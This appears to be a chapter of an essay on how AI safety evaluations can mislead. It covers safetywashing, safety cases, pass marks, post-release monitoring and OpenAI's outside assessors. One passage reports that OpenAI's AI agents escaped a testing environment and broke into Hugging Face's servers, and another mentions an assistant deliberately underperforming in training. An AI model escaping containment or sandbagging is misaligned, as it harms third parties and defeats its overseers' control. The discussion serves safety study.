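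She also has to make sure that the score measures the filter's effect. A newer model may refuse more harmful requests even without the filter because it interprets them more accurately, so she should test the same model with and without the filter.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found this kind of confusion in many safety benchmarks. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one score. They weighted the tests so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 percent. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on this score and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings.

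Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences did badly because their scores correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which an AI system grades conversations, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so MT-Bench gave developers little information that an ordinary ability test would not. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting improvements in ability as progress on safety.

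An improvement on a safety benchmark can be valuable even when scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If a larger model misunderstands fewer instructions, its users are safer, but the developer should not credit its safety research for the improvement. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

In 2025, Roytburg and Miller extended the criticism to red-teaming when researchers use it as a stand-in for questions about values. More recently, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December 2026, of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

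### Safety cases and the search for confirmation

A *safety case* lays out the claims behind a judgment that a system is safe enough for a given use, and the evidence for each. Anthropic's current policy recommends safety cases to AI developers. Writing one can show where evidence is missing. In the example, the main claim might be that releasing the model will not significantly help attackers. That depends on three other claims: the filter blocks most attempts, staff catch the rest quickly, and nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter. Writing these down makes it clear that the researcher's test supports only the first.

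According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and several other industries followed. In one well-known failure of the method, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. The Nimrod Review, an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was already safe, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

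Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this a general weakness of safety cases. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks they should look for ways the system could cause harm.

AI developers are especially exposed to this problem if they only start writing the safety case when the model is ready to launch. Feakins and colleagues criticize much of the work on AI safety cases for arguing, in effect, that a model is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. Engineers make aircraft engines safe by making choices throughout the design that reduce the chance of harm, and the tests before takeoff are one part of the evidence.

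To avoid what they call "paper safety", Feakins and colleagues recommend that AI developers borrow more of the original method:

- A hazard log lists each known hazard and helps the company assign the work of reducing it.
- A named risk owner decides whether to accept the risk that remains or to spend more on reducing it.
- Developers gather evidence from the first design decisions until they retire the system.

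The hazard log would help the researcher most, because she could list model theft as an open hazard long before launch. The risk owner is a weaker protection, because a company could give the role to an executive who wants to launch.

Under British safety law, companies generally must reduce risks until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues think this principle could help with AI, where even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to outweigh everything else. But it is hard to say what cost would be grossly disproportionate to preventing extinction, so the principle gives little guidance in the cases that worry people most. The researchers also expect many quantitative methods used in other industries to work poorly for general-purpose AI.

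Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", and some AI researchers have suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered and rejected risk cases. That is a reason for caution, but a second team assigned to argue against release would address Leveson's criticism quite directly.

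### What counts as a failure, and who can overrule it?

Researchers can look for a dated document, written before testing, that specifies the test, the pass mark and who decides. Without one, people can decide that a disappointing result is good enough. Even a result that everyone accepts may have no lasting effect, as when British police chiefs adopted a fairer match threshold for facial recognition and reversed the change a month later.

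The document also has to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a bad filter has a 20 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company can run three independent tests and report the best one, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Repairing a filter and testing it again is reasonable, but the company should use new attacks and report the earlier failures.

A company can also lower a pass mark by redefining its terms. If it promises that a filter will block "attacks" and later changes this to "severe attacks", the filter might pass without blocking anything more. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism" on a larger scale. They argue that these groups have replaced traditional safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives, which speed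 up the military's adoption of AI and lower safety and security thresholds. In their view, talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has made these groups tolerate too much risk. They want the general-purpose models used in defense to meet established thresholds.

Feakins and colleagues describe a milder version of the same problem, in which AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. However, they point out that advanced AI lacks the regulations and industry standards that engineers in other fields use to set their requirements. It is therefore easier to demand established thresholds for a weapon that contains an AI model than for the model itself.

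In the example, the head of product can overrule a failed test and is also responsible for the launch date. The researcher asks the company to give the power to overrule to someone else, or at least to require the head of product to send the board written reasons for overruling a test.

### What would people use instead?

A researcher can run her misuse tests on competitors' products and on models that anyone can download. If those models complete the same attacks, holding back her own model protects few people. She should also check whether attackers already use those models and whether a competitor is about to release a model.

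Researchers sometimes compare a release with a world in which nobody has such a model. Others make the opposite mistake of assuming that, without the release, the least careful competitor would take the whole market. That assumption can justify almost any release, so researchers who make it need evidence about what the competitor can offer.

The downloadable models in the example complete some simple attacks but no difficult ones. The researcher estimates a total of 0 to 6 units of harm from the alternatives people would use and the benefits they would miss, with a best guess of 2.

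### What will the company measure after release?

A company's promise to monitor a model means little unless the company has set a budget, put someone in charge and decided what result would make it withdraw the model. The usual mistake is to treat a lack of reported attacks as evidence of safety. The filter's records contain only the attacks it caught, so they can't show whether others succeeded.

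Staff therefore need to check a random sample of the conversations that the filter allowed. If one in 10,000 of these involves serious misuse, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including a case. Staff would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance. Another AI system could screen the conversations first, though it might miss the same attacks as the filter.

Monitoring also lets the researcher correct her estimates. If she finds that the filter prevents only half of the misuse, not the 70 percent she estimated, the company can improve the filter or restrict access right away, instead of learning about the failures from a newspaper a year later.

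### Which number decides the answer

With the researcher's best guesses, the harm formula from the previous section gives 9.2 units of expected harm without the filter and 6.5 with it, a reduction of 2.7. The table shows the filter's effect on expected harm when she changes one guess at a time. A positive number means the filter increases harm.

| Quantity | Range | Change in expected harm at the low end | Change in expected harm at the high end |
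|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of release without the filter | 20% to 90% | +2.1 | −6.3 |
| Share of misuse harm the filter prevents | 50% to 90% | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Other harms from the model | 1 to 10 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Harm from what people would use instead | 0 to 6 | −2.1 | −3.9 |

The filter reduces harm if the chance that the company would release the model without it is above about 38 percent, and increases harm otherwise. Only that chance changes the answer, so the researcher should next find out how the company made its earlier launch decisions. More precise tests of the filter would be less useful for this decision, although she needs them for other reasons.

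The same calculation can help her choose a pass mark, since the filter has to be better if the company would otherwise have waited.

| Chance of release without the filter | Share of misuse harm the filter must prevent to avoid increasing total harm |
|---|---|
| 90% | Any amount |
| 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 93% |

These results depend on her ranges. If the other harms are 10 units and the filter prevents only half of the misuse, the filter increases expected harm by 0.9 units, though neither change alone would make it harmful on net. Someone who thinks the model could contribute to human extinction would reject her upper limit of 10 units for the other harms. With her other best guesses unchanged, the filter does net harm if those harms exceed 13 units. She can use the calculation to identify where she and a more worried colleague disagree, but not to settle the disagreement.

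### Can a bad result reach outsiders?

A failed test may not stop a release if only the people who want to launch see the result. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. This account comes from *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

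Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose details or link the dismissals to METR.

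Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. The three wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

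The public evidence can't establish who is right. A company has to protect confidential information, and employment disputes often involve facts that it can't publish. Much depends on whether the rules were clear, as OpenAI said, or the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, as Korbak and colleagues wrote. If they are right, other employees have good reason to fear sharing bad results with outsiders, even if OpenAI did not intend to discourage them. The three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, which would help whichever account is true.

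They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit outside assessors. OpenAI went ahead with the program, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants on November 16. But Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

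The terms allow some unfavorable findings to become public. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, but a board committee receives the full version. Transluce can also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

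However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These include models awaiting release, so the public could not learn of a failed test in time to object. OpenAI has a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a published weakness could help attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That works well if the company also delays the release until it has fixed them.

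### The researcher's choices

If the researcher builds the filter, she can at least state what her results do not support. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research assistant won't sabotage its work, after training in which AI systems argue against each other. One step requires evidence that the assistant did not deliberately avoid good strategies during training. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to get this evidence, and that a strong argument is therefore not currently possible. However, other people can leave out such statements, as HireVue did when it announced the results of its audit.

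A stopping rule is harder to ignore. The researcher could agree to build the filter only if the company first commits to delaying the release if the filter fails. She has the most bargaining power before she starts, when the company still needs her. But managers can abandon the rule later, and a badly chosen rule can do harm by keeping a useful filter off a model that the company releases anyway. She could reduce that risk by applying the rule to the release, so that if the filter fails, the company delays the launch instead of going ahead without a filter.

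Publication lets outsiders check the results and makes it harder for the company to misrepresent them. It can also show attackers where the filter is weak. A researcher can reduce that risk by publishing the method and overall failure rates but withholding successful attacks, though readers will then be able to verify less. If she publishes without permission, she may lose her job and her access to the next model. If the results are good, another company may copy the filter and cite her tests instead of running its own.

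Wei Dai's argument might persuade a researcher who is building a safety filter to leave it to someone else and work on a hidden problem. This makes the most sense if several colleagues could build the filter equally well and she has a specific problem in mind. Someone who is good at building filters may have no talent for philosophy, and some problems get little attention because they are unimportant. If the company would have released the model anyway, her switch could also leave the public with a worse filter.

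She could also decline the work. The usual objection is that the company will hire someone less careful. If her replacement's filter prevents only 50 percent of the misuse, while hers would prevent 70 percent, and the chance of release stays at 90 percent, expected harm is 8.3 units instead of 6.5. Her refusal then reduces harm only if it lowers the chance of release below about 64 percent, which one person can rarely do in a large company. A reduction that large is more plausible if few people have the necessary skills or if several colleagues refuse together.

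The objection is weaker if her replacement would be just as good, because she gives up little by refusing. It also doesn't apply to a system that should not exist in any form. An engineer who makes a fictional company's mulching algorithm fairer does no good by being more careful than the next applicant. For the filter in the example, taking the job looks better by her best guesses, provided she can get the pass mark in writing before she starts.
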